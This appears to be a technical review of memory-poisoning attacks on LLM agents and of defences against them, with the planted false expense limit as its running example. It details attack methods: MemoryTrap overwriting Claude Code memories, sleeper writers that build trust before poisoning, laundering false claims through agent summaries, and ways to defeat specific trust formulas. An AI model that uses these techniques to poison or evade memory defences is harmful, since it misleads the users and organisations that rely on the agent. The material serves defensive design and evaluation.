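An operator can also divide one tenant's memory by type of work. *MemoryDojo* gave agents a mixture of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with one shared memory, and planted an instruction aimed at one type of task. In four of the five memory systems, the instruction also affected other types of task, although less often. Separate memories should prevent that spread, but *MemoryDojo* did not test them. They would not protect the type of task the attacker was targeting.

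Smaller partitions also don't protect memory from a process that has permission to write to all of them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps separate memory files for each project, but Cisco found a way to poison all of them at once. Its researcher calls the attack MemoryTrap in OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*. A user asks the agent to set up an untrusted project and approves the installation of a software package. The package then runs a script with the user's permissions, and the script overwrites every project's memory and changes a global setting. In Cisco's demonstration, the agent then recommended storing a secret key directly in the source code.

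The false memories survived new sessions and a restart of the computer. Their age made no difference, because the agent loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, so they no longer have the same authority. However, it treats scripts that run as the user as fully trusted, so such a script can still edit the files.

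In Help Net Security's interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, a Cisco researcher warns that a single poisoned memory could also spread between users. Cisco's published demonstration shows it spreading only between one user's projects and sessions, though spread to colleagues is plausible where a team shares memory or code.

### Microsoft's controls

Microsoft says that Microsoft 365 Copilot stores memories under the same tenant isolation, encryption and retention rules as other mailbox data, and that administrators can control personalisation for the whole organisation. If these controls work as described, they should protect against attackers in other organisations.

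Other controls address attacks inside a tenant. Before Copilot saves a memory, classifiers look for malicious instructions and remove them. For explicit requests to save something, a further check compares the action with what the user was trying to do. Copilot also records memory updates in an audit log that the company's security team can search.

Microsoft gives no test results, so it is hard to know how many attacks its classifiers catch. Dash and colleagues tested four other filters designed for prompt injection, and the best caught 68% of memory attacks with 1% false alarms, but only 42.5% of those that contained no obvious instruction. A plausible but false expense limit is one of these harder cases. The audit log may be more useful here, because investigators with a reason to look could use it to find out when the limit entered memory and which other memories arrived at the same time.

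Microsoft also recommends that systems check memories for relevance, freshness and tampering when retrieving them, although a new false note would pass the freshness check.

### What separation costs

The main drawback of separating tenants is that their agents can no longer learn from one another. Dong and colleagues note that many agents use a common memory because they need a large and varied collection of past tasks. If one customer's agent works out how to fix a billing error, full isolation prevents the next customer's agent from retrieving that solution, so it has to work it out again.

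A new tenant also starts with few genuine notes. If it has four and the agent retrieves five, an added false note will always reach the prompt, whatever its similarity or age.

Experiments give this concern some support, although none compares a new tenant with an established one. In one of MINJA's hospital datasets, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as the number of harmless queries rose from 25 to 100. In the other hospital dataset and the shopping task, success stayed above 80%. More harmless records therefore help protect some memories, probably when those records resemble the victim's question closely enough to displace the planted ones.

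*MemoryDojo* found a more consistent effect after filling each memory with about 50 earlier conversations. In Letta, the share of later tasks that retrieved the poison fell from 55.7% to 7.9%, and the poison no longer affected any later tasks. In two other systems, A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by more than 30 percentage points, but the poison still affected at least one later task in 31% of runs with A-MEM and 45% with Memora.

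An operator could give new tenants a starting set of reviewed records that they can read but not change. Elastic's shared catalogue works roughly like this. Its entries are exempt from decay, but Elastic multiplies their scores by 0.85 so that a user's own memories rank higher when scores are close. A false note in the user's memory would therefore need only a little over 85% of a catalogue entry's relevance score to outrank it, before any adjustment for age or frequent use. Removing the multiplier would protect the reviewed records better, but the agent would be slower to adopt a customer's genuine exceptions to them.

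## How is trust assigned to the source of a memory, and can an attacker gain it?

Elastic's multiplier adjusts a record's rank according to its source, and it favours the user's own notes over reviewed ones. Most defences based on source trust instead lower the rank of anything from outside, so that a recent date and good wording are not enough to put a false note first. Some also reduce trust with age, for true and false notes alike.

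In the expense example, a memory system could base its trust in the €5,000 note on the text, the channel it arrived through, what the same writer has stored before, or a cryptographic signature added when the note was written. The text is the easiest to manipulate because the attacker writes it, but an attacker can get around the others too.

### Trust judged from the text

Some memory systems estimate how reliable a statement is from its wording. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, had a language model do this on a scale from 0 to 1, with lower scores for phrases such as "I think" and higher ones for words such as "confirmed". False statements in a confident style ("Confirmed: the database is now MongoDB, verified") scored 0.96 on average, and hedged ones 0.25. An attacker could therefore get a high score just by wording a false statement confidently, though Singh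 wrote both the scorer and the false statements, so the result doesn't show how often this would work against a real system. The trust check in the study of patient records failed in a similar way.

Filters that look for malicious text have a related weakness. Karunanidhi's four-stage filter caught 83% of malicious instructions hidden in tool output and 74% of those addressed to the model directly, but it let every plain false statement through. The filter could reject a false statement that the user has 15 playlists only if it already had the correct number, 20, from another source, which would make the memory unnecessary.

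*SMSR* turns this into an impossibility theorem. The theorem covers any deterministic filter that decides whether a stored record may enter the prompt using only the content of the record and the question. It assumes that the attacker has unlimited resources and can adapt to the filter, and that for every question there is some fluent text whose embedding is close enough to the question's to meet any threshold. The proof adds a short false claim to a long text on the right topic. The addition barely moves the embedding, so the record still passes and the false claim reaches the model. No such filter can therefore guarantee an attack success rate below 100%.

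The theorem covers worst-case guarantees, not how hard the attacker's text is to find or how often a good filter would miss it. The proof also covers less than the theorem's wording suggests, because it shows only that a false record can pass tests of relevance and fluency. A filter that rejected every record would keep out the false one, but it would be useless. A filter that looked up the current limit in the finance system would fall outside the theorem, because it would no longer judge from content alone.

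The paper's experiment is consistent with the theorem's practical implication. Attacks succeeded 93–100% of the time with no filter, and 87–100% of the time with a filter that combined banned keywords, a rough measure of unusual wording and a test for unusual meaning. Each figure comes from one run of 15 invented company questions, such as one about an expense limit.

### Trust from the channel

Karunanidhi's own product, Aegis, labels each record by the channel it came through. What the user says normally counts as "internal" and gets a trust value of 0.7. Web content, tool output and writes from other agents count as "untrusted" and get 0. A program that writes to the memory can claim less trust than it has, but not more. Software can assign the label automatically because it doesn't depend on whether the record is true.

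Aegis then adds trust to similarity when it ranks records:

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust + other terms

The other terms include one for age. If they are equal for two records, an untrusted false record outranks an internal true one when

s(false) − s(true) > wₜ · (0.7 − 0) / wₛ

The right side is the trust margin, which is how much better an untrusted false record has to match the question than the true record does. Unlike the similarity margin from recency, it works against the attacker. A recency term would reduce the trust margin if the false record were newer.

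Aegis shipped with wₜ = 0.15 and wₛ = 0.60, which gives a margin of 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60, or 0.175. But the false statements echoed the questions and were 0.32 more similar to them than the genuine evidence was. Karunanidhi then tried wₜ = 0.35 and wₛ = 0.45, which raises the margin to 0.544. The table shows the results for 120 questions with three false records each.

| Setting | Accuracy | False records' share of the prompt | False record ranked first |
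|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust term | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, margin 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, margin 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped setting made no measurable difference, since chance could easily explain the gap between 0.300 and 0.317. The larger margin helped, but the memory still retained only 56% of its utility.

The margin a memory needs depends on how closely its true records match the questions. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a false note can beat the true expense note, which scores 0.86, by at most 0.14. Even the shipped margin would keep the false note in second place if nothing else separated the two. Records of ordinary conversation usually match later questions less closely, so a false note can beat them by more.

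### When the true record comes from outside

In that experiment, only the false records had the untrusted label, so the label alone was practically enough to identify them. Karunanidhi therefore built two more versions of the memory.

In one test, harmless untrusted records made up 18.7% of the memory and false records made up 1.2%. The larger trust weight still raised accuracy under attack, from 0.317 to 0.700. But none of the harmless untrusted records contained an answer, so removing them from the prompt also removed distractions. For this reason, Karunanidhi treats 0.700 as an upper bound.

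In the other version there was no attack, but the records containing the answers came through an untrusted channel. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without the trust term to 0.042 with the larger weight. None of these records reached the prompt for any of the 120 questions. To be included, an untrusted record had to exceed trusted ones by 0.544 in similarity, and a memory of about 250 rounds of conversation nearly always holds fifteen trusted records within that distance. The system declined to answer in 96% of cases rather than invent an answer.

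The larger penalty weight completely excluded genuine evidence from untrusted sources, but the attacker's records still took 8.8% of the places in the prompt because they echoed the questions and the genuine evidence did not. The penalty also creates a new attack, since anyone who can get a true record labelled as untrusted can remove it from the results.

A memory whose evidence is all untrusted is an extreme case. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional to the share of untrusted evidence, so a memory that gets 10% of its evidence from untrusted channels would lose about 10% of its answerable questions. The untrusted share could be much higher for a support agent that learns new delivery addresses from customers' emails.

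Karunanidhi concludes that no weight works in a score of this form, because any weight large enough to stop the attacker also shuts out honest untrusted records. He proposes capping untrusted records' share of the prompt instead, but does not test this. The conclusion is plausible, though it rests on two measured weights and an argument about those in between. The study also used only one memory system, one embedding model and 120 questions. Its attacker wrote each false statement in a single attempt, so a more determined attacker would probably do better. Karunanidhi reported a failure in the default settings of his own product, which counts in the study's favour.

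### Source trust against other kinds of poisoning

*MemPoison* (the benchmark of 1,227 poisoning cases, not the paper of the same name about surviving forgetting) tested a ranking that favours reliable sources. The table compares this ranking with no defence and with a check for inconsistencies before the memory stores a record. The figures are the share of cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurred.

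| Kind of attack | No defence | Source reweighting | Consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false record | 45.4% | 43.7% | 4.8% |
| Several plausible records that mislead in combination | 51.7% | 17.0% | 22.5% |
| A record that matters only in a certain situation | 76.7% | 71.8% | 27.8% |
| All cases | 62.6% | 52.4% | 20.1% |

Reweighting worked well only against attacks that need several records in the prompt at once, probably because pushing down one record breaks the combination. It made almost no difference against single-record attacks, such as the false expense limit.

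The consistency check did much better, but it could also refuse a genuine change to the expense limit, which contradicts the old record just as a false one does. Accuracy on ordinary tasks stayed near 94% with either defence, but those tasks ran without any contradictory write, so they may not show how often this would happen. Combining reweighting, the consistency check and a filter for unusual records reduced attack success to 10.7%.

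### Taking the lower of two scores

To limit the effect of confident wording, Singh sets each statement's reliability r to the lower of its channel's trust and its wording's score. A hedged statement from the finance team can therefore score below the team's usual level, but a confident web page can't score above the level for web pages.

Singh's memory system, Nous, keeps several possible values for each fact, each with a probability. When a statement arrives, Nous multiplies the probability of the stated value by r, multiplies each of the others by an equal share of 1 − r, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

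Suppose the limit is either €500 or €5,000, and web pages have a trust of 0.2. Each page that gives the limit as €5,000 multiplies the odds in favour of €5,000 by 0.2 / 0.8, or a quarter, so flooding the memory with such pages makes the false limit less likely. At a trust of 0.5, the factor is 1 and repetition has no effect. Above 0.5, every repetition helps the attacker.

Singh simulated up to 50 false statements against four trusted ones, with 400 trials for each setting. The capped memory never adopted the false value. A memory that always accepted the latest value and one that judged trust by wording both adopted it after one false statement. A majority vote withstood three false statements but not ten. The cap worked for channels with a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, as expected from the arithmetic.

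The same arithmetic works against true corrections. If the company raises its limit and the news arrives through a channel with a trust of 0.2, each repetition raises the memory's confidence in the old limit. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel with a trust of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the noisiest cases.

An attacker may also be able to defeat the cap. With more than two candidate values, the break-even trust is 1 divided by the number of values, so it falls to 0.25 with four. An attacker could write a few other false limits first, then flood the memory with €5,000 through a channel with a trust of 0.4. This follows from the published formula, but Singh did not test it. The simulation also assumed that every channel already had the right level of trust.

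### Trust from a writer's past behaviour

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, describes a memory that several agents share on one user's computer. Each agent has a trust score that starts at 1.0, and the system blocks an agent from writing or deleting once its score falls below 0.3. Each signal about the agent's behaviour changes the score by

δ / (1 + 0.01 · n)

where δ is the size of the signal and n is the number of signals so far. A write that the system flags counts −0.03, and one that contradicts other records −0.02. Consistent writes earn +0.01, and a recall that the system has verified +0.015.

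A new agent needs 27 flagged writes to lose 0.7, rather than 24, because the division makes each signal count slightly less than the one before. Bhardwaj includes this damping so that a long record resists sudden change, but it also protects an attacker who behaves well at first. The table assumes that good behaviour can't raise the score above 1.0.

| Good signals before the attack | Flagged writes before the block |
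|---|---|
| 0 | 27 |
| 100 | 53 |
| 1,000 | About 290 |

A recency-bias attack needs far fewer writes than this. An attacker who rewrote the false expense note every two weeks could continue for about a year, even if the system flagged every copy and the attacker did nothing to regain trust. If the attacker also made three consistent writes for each flagged one, they would roughly cancel the loss of trust, and the attacker might never be blocked. If the system noticed only that the first false note contradicted the true one, the attacker's trust score would fall to 0.98.

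The block also leaves the agent's earlier notes in place. But SuperLocalMemory records who created each memory and who changed it, so an administrator could find and remove everything a blocked agent wrote.

Bhardwaj's test used a different rule from the one above. An agent's trust started at 0.667 and was the share of good evidence in all the evidence so far. After 200 operations, honest agents scored about 0.95 and an agent that wrote poison throughout scored 0.048. A "sleeper", which behaved normally for 100 operations and then wrote contradictory content, fell from 0.902 to 0.249. Its final score was only slightly below the threshold, so the sleeper could probably have made most of its bad writes before it was blocked. The test is only weak evidence about the rule that starts every agent at 1.0.

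Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, look for patterns across several records instead of scoring one writer at a time. Their detector checks, without a language model, whether a batch of memories shares writers, arrived in a burst, or came from overlapping contexts. A language model then judges only the borderline batches.

The pattern detector caught many attacks that were hard to recognise one record at a time. A judge that read each entry separately caught 31% of poisoned records with Llama-3.1-70B and none with a smaller Mistral model, while the pattern detector caught at least 93% with each model. Over 12 attacks and 48 combinations of models, search methods and datasets, the full system raised the median detection rate from 30% to 100%. Deshmukh and Das give an upper limit of about 8.2% for false alarms. Such a limit holds on average, as long as normal batches in use resemble the ones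 the developers used for calibration.

The detector might catch an attacker who floods the memory with new records, but one false note every two weeks isn't a burst. An attacker with several accounts could also spread the writes across them. But a finance team that updates all its policies on the same morning would produce a burst from a single writer, so some of the best records might look suspicious.

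### Signatures

A signature prevents someone from adding a record without going through the approved software. In *SMSR*, a server combines a secret key with each record's text, session and timestamp to produce a short code. When someone asks a question, the system recomputes the codes and ignores any record whose code doesn't match. An attacker with direct access to the database but not to the key can't produce a valid code.

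Signing reduced the success of such attacks from 93–100% to zero. Attacks by a legitimate user still succeeded 93–100% of the time, because the server signed that user's false records like any others. An email that the agent saves through the normal route would also get a valid signature.

*SMSR* has a second layer for this case. It retrieves 20 signed records, draws five random sets of five from them, and has the model answer from each set. A judge labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label wins. A single false record has a 5-in-20 chance of being in any set, so it appears in at least three of the five sets about 10.4% of the time. The paper treats this as the upper limit on attack success, however persuasive the record is. In 450 trials, the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time. With three false records, the limit rises to 68%.

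Random sampling treats true records the same way. If only one record gave the true expense limit, there would be only about a 10% chance of that record appearing in most of the sets. In the paper's tests, which used a smaller store, accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 90% to 85%, so those answers probably did not all depend on single records. The judge is another difficulty, because outside a test it would not normally be given the correct limit. The method also takes ten model calls per question.

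Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, study an attacker who takes over a component that is allowed to write to memory, such as a plugin. The attacker adds false notes about the agent's own work, for example that it has already validated the source of a medical record, and the agent then skips the validation. Rahman and Kim built a defence that used signatures alone, without *SMSR*'s random sampling. Reworded forgeries had valid signatures and succeeded 99% of the time with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and 44% with Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as with no defence.

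The two GPT models were probably more vulnerable because they correctly interpreted the hint that the work was already done. Rahman and Kim infer that the threat grows as models improve, but three models from 2024 are weak evidence for a trend.

Their own defence checks for completed work in a separate log instead of relying on the memory. The agent's trusted code adds an entry to this log only when a safety step actually runs. Before the agent skips a step, the software looks for a matching entry about the same subject. If it finds none, the agent has to carry out the step. None of the 300 reworded forgery attempts on each model succeeded, and the software never blocked a skip that the log supported.

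The log protects only the decisions that developers connect to it. It also has no expiry rule, so a source the agent validated a year ago would still count as validated, even if its contents had changed. A false expense limit is harder to handle because it is a claim about the company, not about something the agent did. A company could extend the idea by accepting a new limit only when the finance system's log contains an approved change. Rahman and Kim did not test this extension, which amounts to checking the limit against a trusted source outside the memory.

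### Laundering

An attacker can also gain trust by getting a trusted system to repeat the false claim. Suppose an email gives the expense limit as €5,000. The agent reads it and saves the summary "The expense limit is now €5,000" to its memory. If the memory assigns trust based on who wrote the record, the email is untrusted, but the summary, which is also newer, gets the same trust as the agent. Louck (2026) calls this laundering in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*.

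Laundering gets around most of the defences above. In Aegis, a summary labelled as internal would face no trust penalty. SuperLocalMemory would rate it by the agent's good track record. In Singh's simulation, sending the false statements through a trusted tool raised attack success from zero to 100%. *SMSR* tested a similar route, in which an ordinary user talked to the agent, which then wrote and signed the false record. The record was among the candidates for retrieval in every trial. Signing made no difference in this test, but random sampling reduced the attack's success rate from 65.3% without a defence to 5.3%.

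According to Karunanidhi's summary, Louck identifies three ways untrusted text can gain authority. The agent can summarise it, a trusted tool can repeat it, or the attacker can plant several records that seem to confirm one another. Louck proposes tying a record's authority to its true origin, which a trusted monitor logs when the memory stores the record. The attacker can't influence this monitor. Anything derived from an untrusted record is also untrusted, including the agent's summary and the tool's repetition. A record can gain authority only through a controlled check for corroboration.

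Louck gives a machine-checked proof that this is sufficient, and that defences based on content or on an ordinary history of derivations are not. According to Karunanidhi, Louck also reports no successful attacks and no loss of legitimate use. The proof applies to a model of the system in which the monitor knows every record's origin. Building such a monitor is difficult, and Singh, who reaches a similar conclusion, leaves it to future work.

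Software can't easily tell which parts of a prompt influenced a summary, so the safe choice is to assume that all of them did. One untrusted email would then make every note from that session untrusted, and a support agent that reads emails all day would soon have very few trusted notes. If the memory also ranked untrusted records much lower, it would start to resemble Karunanidhi's version in which the answers came from outside and accuracy fell to 0.042.

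Louck's design reduces this drawback by restricting what the agent may do with an untrusted record. The agent could tell an employee that an email gives the limit as €5,000, but it could not approve a claim on that basis.

*SAFE-Mem* (2026) filters records by authority before ranking them. Records without the necessary authority are never ranked, so a recent date or close wording can't get them retrieved. Attack success stayed between 6.2% and 7.1% however many records the system retrieved, because retrieving more only adds permitted records. The protection still depends on the authority labels, so a laundered summary with the agent's own authority would pass the filter unless the system had traced it back to the email.

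## How should age, source and tenant be combined when memories are ranked?

*SAFE-Mem* excludes records that lack the necessary authority, then ranks the rest by similarity alone. A memory that stores changing facts usually needs some preference for newer records, so many designs combine recency and source trust in one score. A recent record can then rank highly even if its source is untrusted.

### Freshness can cancel trust

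Suppose the finance memory weights similarity at 0.6, recency at 0.25 and trust at 0.15, with a 30-day half-life for recency. The true note (€500) is 90 days old and has a trust score of 0.7. The false note (€5,000) arrived by email yesterday and has a trust score of 0. Both have a similarity of 0.86 to an employee's question.

| Part of the score | True note | False note |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 0.516 | 0.516 |
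| Recency | 0.031 | 0.244 |
| Trust | 0.105 | 0 |
| Total | 0.652 | 0.760 |

The false note gains 0.213 from its age and loses only 0.105 from its source. It would still rank first even if its similarity were almost 0.18 lower. If both notes have equal similarity, the trust term keeps the true note ahead of a day-old false one only until the true note is about 25 days old.

The trust term stops a false note with equal similarity from leading indefinitely. The lead ends when the false note is about 32 days old, because its recency advantage shrinks while the trust penalty stays the same. An attacker would have to write a new copy every month to keep the lead.

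To cancel the 0.213, the trust weight would have to exceed 0.213 / 0.7, or about 0.30, which is twice its present value. The three weights would then add up to more than 1, but dividing each by their sum corrects this without changing the ranking. The trust weight needs to be at least 1.22 times the recency weight, or 1.43 times if the true note is so old that its recency value is practically zero.

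Even then, similarity would decide between the two notes, and an attacker who copied the question's wording could gain up to 0.14. The trust weight would have to be about 0.42 to offset that gain as well. An untrusted record would then need nearly 0.50 more similarity than a trusted record of the same age, which is close to the margin of 0.544 that shut out honest untrusted evidence in Karunanidhi's experiment. Recency would offset most of this penalty for an email written yesterday, but none of it for an honest email as old as the finance team's note. These figures are calculated from the formula because Karunanidhi's tests varied the trust weight but not the age of the records.

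### A true update can look just like an attack

Now suppose that the finance director, who is travelling, emails that the limit is €100 from today because of a wave of fraudulent claims. The memory labels this email as untrusted too. The email is true and urgent, but it has the same similarity, age and trust as the false note.

No formula that uses only those three numbers can accept one note and reject the other. The designs below therefore differ in how they treat both notes, and in whether they allow other evidence to tell them apart.

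### Multiplying trust by recency

If the system multiplies similarity, trust and recency, any record with a trust of 0 scores 0. The false note and the emergency limit then rank behind every trusted record with a positive score.

This result depends on emails having a trust of zero. If their trust were 0.2, the false note's trust times recency would be 0.2 × 0.977, or 0.195, against 0.7 × 0.125, or 0.088, for the true note. The false note could then win with less than half the true note's similarity. In a product, halving a record's trust has the same effect as ageing it by one half-life. Lowering trust from 0.7 to 0.2 is therefore equivalent to about 54 days of ageing here, so an email would outrank any equally similar internal record more than 54 days older, and would continue to do so as both aged.

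Some published systems multiply similarity by trust but ignore recency. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a shared memory for groups of agents, calculates trust from a record's whole ancestry, so an untrusted ancestor lowers a summary's score even if the summary itself looks unremarkable.

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests how such a weight affects poisoning. The paper's system consults a memory of past attacks to decide whether a language model should answer a request. Each record pairs the conditions for blocking a request with those for allowing a similar harmless one. The researchers wrote false records directly into this memory to make the system refuse harmless requests. When unvetted records had full weight and the poison rate was 20%, refusals rose from 10.8% to 32.1%. When unvetted records had a weight of 0.1, the system never retrieved the false ones and refusals returned to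 10.8%.

Poisoning in the other direction, meant to get harmful requests through, had little effect even at full weight. The success rate never exceeded 2.5%, compared with 2.1% for a clean memory.

The weight of 0.1 probably worked by excluding the false records altogether. MEMBRANE rescales cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, so a record at right angles to the request scores 0.5. An unvetted record can score at most 0.1, which is below almost any vetted record, however irrelevant. The weight would therefore also exclude useful unvetted records. MEMBRANE learns from live traffic too, which improved its combined score for blocking attacks and allowing harmless requests in 11 of 12 tests. If its new records had a weight of 0.1 until somebody vetted them, most of that improvement would be delayed.

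Adding recency to the ranking would weaken the protection that trust weighting provides. An age difference of about 3.3 half-lives cancels a tenfold difference in trust, so with a 30-day half-life, a new false record would outrank equally similar vetted records more than 100 days old.

### Ranking by trust first

A stricter design sorts records by trust first and uses similarity and age only to order records with equal trust. The finance team's latest limit then ranks above its older ones, and no email, however new, outranks any of them.

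If the memory retrieves fifteen records and holds at least fifteen trusted ones, the emergency limit never reaches the prompt. Without a minimum similarity, even an irrelevant trusted record, such as a note about the office plants, would rank above the emergency limit.

*SAFE-Mem* is similar to this design but more flexible. It gives every claim one of five levels, ranging from a description of what somebody wrote to a permission to act. An outside email can establish only a description, so the agent could use the director's email to answer "Has anyone written about the expense limit?", but probably not "How much may I claim?" If the user explicitly asks the agent to save the email's contents, the claim can rise to the level named in the request.

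The test of *SAFE-Mem* shows why this flexibility matters. The table gives results with GPT-5.6-terra on the benchmark by Dash and colleagues. "Recall" is the share of explicit requests to remember something for which the agent could later answer from memory.

| Defence | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 75.9% |
| Withholding everything derived from outside content | 2.7% | 9.6% |
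| *SAFE-Mem* | 2.6% | 86.3% |

The middle row is Louck's design from *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, as implemented by the developers of *SAFE-Mem*. Louck reported no loss of legitimate use, in sharp contrast to the result here. A competitor's implementation may perform worse than the original, but the design itself could plausibly cause the loss. Users often ask an agent to remember something in the same message as an outside document, and a rule that accepts or rejects whole records discards the request along with the document. *SAFE-Mem* evaluates each sentence separately.

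When two equally trusted claims contradict each other, *SAFE-Mem* does not prefer the newer one. It marks both as contested, and the agent reports the disagreement. An ordinary annual change to the expense limit could therefore leave the agent unable to tell which limit applies. Using age to break the tie would solve this, but it would also let a newer false note with finance-level trust, perhaps from a stolen account, outrank the correct limit.

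### Capping the places for untrusted records

Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how much of the prompt untrusted records can occupy. Suppose the memory retrieves fifteen records and at most three can be untrusted. The true note then competes only with other trusted records for the remaining twelve places, so a newer email can't push it out. The false note still reaches the prompt, but so does the emergency limit, so the agent can detect that two sources conflict.

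The size of the cap matters a lot. Karunanidhi's false records took three of the fifteen places, so a cap of three would have changed nothing. A cap of one might not be enough either, because accuracy was still only 0.475 with the larger trust weight, when false records took an average of 1.3 places.

An attacker could also fill all three places with new notes and keep the emergency limit out. Allowing each source only one place would make this harder, provided the attacker can't easily create more sources. The cap could also exclude useful records when there is no attack. When Karunanidhi labelled all the useful evidence as untrusted, untrusted records filled about half of the prompt with no defence on. A cap of three would remove more than half of those records, and the effect on accuracy would depend on whether the remaining three contained the answer. None of this has been tested directly.

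A cap also leaves the final choice to the language model, which may not pay enough attention to the source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) found that models followed confident wording and ignored a passive source label. In tests of *SAFE-Mem*, however, labelling unauthorised claims seemed to help, though less than withholding them. Attack success with GPT-5.6-terra was 26.7% without a defence, 6.2% when the model saw the claims with a label, and 2.6% when they were withheld. The corresponding rates with GPT-4o-mini were 49.8%, 19.6% and 6.2%.

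### Limiting who can replace a record

A cap protects the true note only while that note is in searchable memory, and supersession can remove it. In *MEMOIR* (2026), a newer record retires an older one if their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, a detector finds a contradiction, and more than 60% of the model judges vote for the replacement. None of these conditions depends on the source, so the false expense note could meet all three. *MEMOIR* keeps the retired record, so a mistake can be reversed.

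*DuplexLedger* (2026), a benchmark for speech agents that listen and talk at the same time, includes a memory with a stricter rule. A later statement can replace an active value only if the system classifies it as an update and gives it a high enough score. This would stop a passing remark from overwriting a fact, but it might not stop "The limit is now €5,000", which already has the form of an update.

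A source condition closes this gap by letting a record retire another only if its own source is at least as trusted. An email then could not retire the finance team's note. Wang describes such a policy but does not test it against a lying source. *SAFE-Mem* applies a similar rule when it answers a question. It accepts the claim with the highest authority and marks contradictory claims as contested.

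The source condition protects the true note from removal but doesn't affect ranking. Under the additive score, the false note would still come first, as would the emergency limit. The source condition also can't prevent mistakes between equally trusted records. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), which tests agent memories over long periods, one system filed a permanent allergy under the person's current state of health, and a passing cold then superseded it.

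### Faster decay for untrusted sources

*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) makes records from less trusted sources fade faster. It multiplies the decay rate by 1 + 2 · (1 − trust), so a record with zero trust fades three times as fast as one with full trust. In the expense example, the false note's half-life would fall from 30 days to 10.

This does nothing against a note written a moment ago, because every decay curve starts at 1. The formula even helps the day-old false note slightly. The true note's trust of 0.7 shortens its half-life too, to about 19 days, so its recency value after 90 days is 0.036 instead of 0.125. The false note's value drops only from 0.977 to 0.933, so the gap between them grows from 0.852 to 0.897.

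Faster decay does help later, because with the 0.15 trust weight in place, the false note would lose its lead after about 12 days instead of 32. However, an attacker could respond by writing the note again every week or so, and a true emergency limit would also fade unless the director repeated it.

No measurement supports the trust-weighted forgetting formula, because it never took effect. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the software called the forgetting code for every fact, but the code looked for a column in the wrong table. The column was in a neighbouring table, where it held data for 4,340 records. Nothing crashed, so the developers didn't find the fault until they checked whether the mechanism changed any results.

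Liu and colleagues tested selective fading, but on suspicious records rather than records from untrusted sources. Under their defence, a false note could also do harm between its arrival and the next repair cycle.

### Making new records wait

Faster decay fails on the first day, so a designer could instead withhold recency credit until a record has been in memory for a while. With a seven-day wait for untrusted records, the day-old false note would score 0.516 and the true note 0.652. The false note would still score lower even if it copied the question's exact wording.

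On the seventh day the false note would receive its recency credit and rank first until it was about 32 days old. The wait gives the company a week to notice the note, but only delays the attack if nobody does. An attacker can also write new copies in advance so that one is always past the waiting period. A 32-day wait would prevent the false note from ranking first if both notes matched the question equally well. If the false note copied the question's wording, the wait would have to be about 100 days. These figures are calculated from the scoring formula, not measured in an experiment.

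The wait should apply only to untrusted records. If it applied to all records, the finance team's own new limit would score 0.621 during its first week and rank below the old limit, which scores 0.652. The emergency email would still have to wait a week, which defeats its purpose.

### The designs compared

The table assumes the weights and notes above, equal similarity, fifteen retrieved records and plenty of trusted ones. The last three designs rank records by the additive score.

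| Design | False limit | Emergency limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score | First for about a month | First | Built; trust tested, but not against age |
| Product, untrusted trust of 0 | Not retrieved | Not retrieved | Similarity × trust tested; recency added here |
| Product, untrusted trust of 0.2 | First indefinitely | First | Derived here |
| Trust first, then age | Not retrieved | Not retrieved | Authority filter tested; age rule derived here |
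| Cap of three untrusted places | In the prompt beside the true limit | In the prompt beside the old limit | Proposed only |
| Supersession by equal or higher trust | First, but can't retire the true limit | First, but can't retire the old limit | Similar rule built into *SAFE-Mem* |
| Faster decay for untrusted sources | First for about 12 days | First | Built, but never took effect |
| Seven-day wait for untrusted records | Second for a week, then first | Second for a week, then first | Derived here |

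Ranking by trust first is probably best for an expense limit, because the company can require changes to come through the finance team. A support agent gets most of its new information from customers' emails, so a cap seems better there, combined with a rule that those emails can't retire reviewed records.

Urgent updates need a separate route that uses evidence the ranking score doesn't contain. Louck's design raises a record's authority only when at least two independent sources support it, such as two separately authenticated channels. A director's email and a matching entry in the finance system would be enough, but five copies of the same email would not. *PerMIT* (2026) asks the user to confirm a claim. If the user accepts, the system creates a new, endorsed record and leaves the original labelled as untrusted, so nobody can later mistake the email for an approved policy.

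### Tenant first, then source, then age

The order of the checks matters as much as the weights. The tenant filter should come first, because other tenants' new records can otherwise crowd out the victim's own, as the travel agency's notes did. Trust in a source also depends on the tenant, since a finance team may set its own company's expense limit but not another company's.

Source rules should come next, before ranking. Suppose the system instead shortlists ten records by similarity and recency, then removes the untrusted ones. With the weights above, the true note scores 0.547 before trust is added. A brand-new email needs a similarity of about 0.50 to beat it, so ten loosely related emails could fill the shortlist. The source rule would then remove all ten and leave the employee with no answer. If the system applied the source rule first, the emails would never compete with the true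 note. Both *SAFE-Mem* and *MAP-Graph* check whether a record is eligible before they rank it.

The system should consider age last, after tenant and source, when it can use age to choose between a trusted source's old and new statements. A cap is compatible with this order if the system ranks trusted and untrusted records separately, then fills the places allotted to each group. The system should follow the same order when deciding whether a new record supersedes an old one, comparing it only with records from the same tenant and checking its source before its date.

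Users within a company may need looser isolation than separate memories provide. *SAFE-Mem* lets them share records but limits each user's authority to that user's own affairs. Its developers tested this against the patient-record attack of Dong and colleagues.

| Defence | Attacks that ran | Useful memories removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0% |
| Separate memory for each user | 0% | 71.4% |
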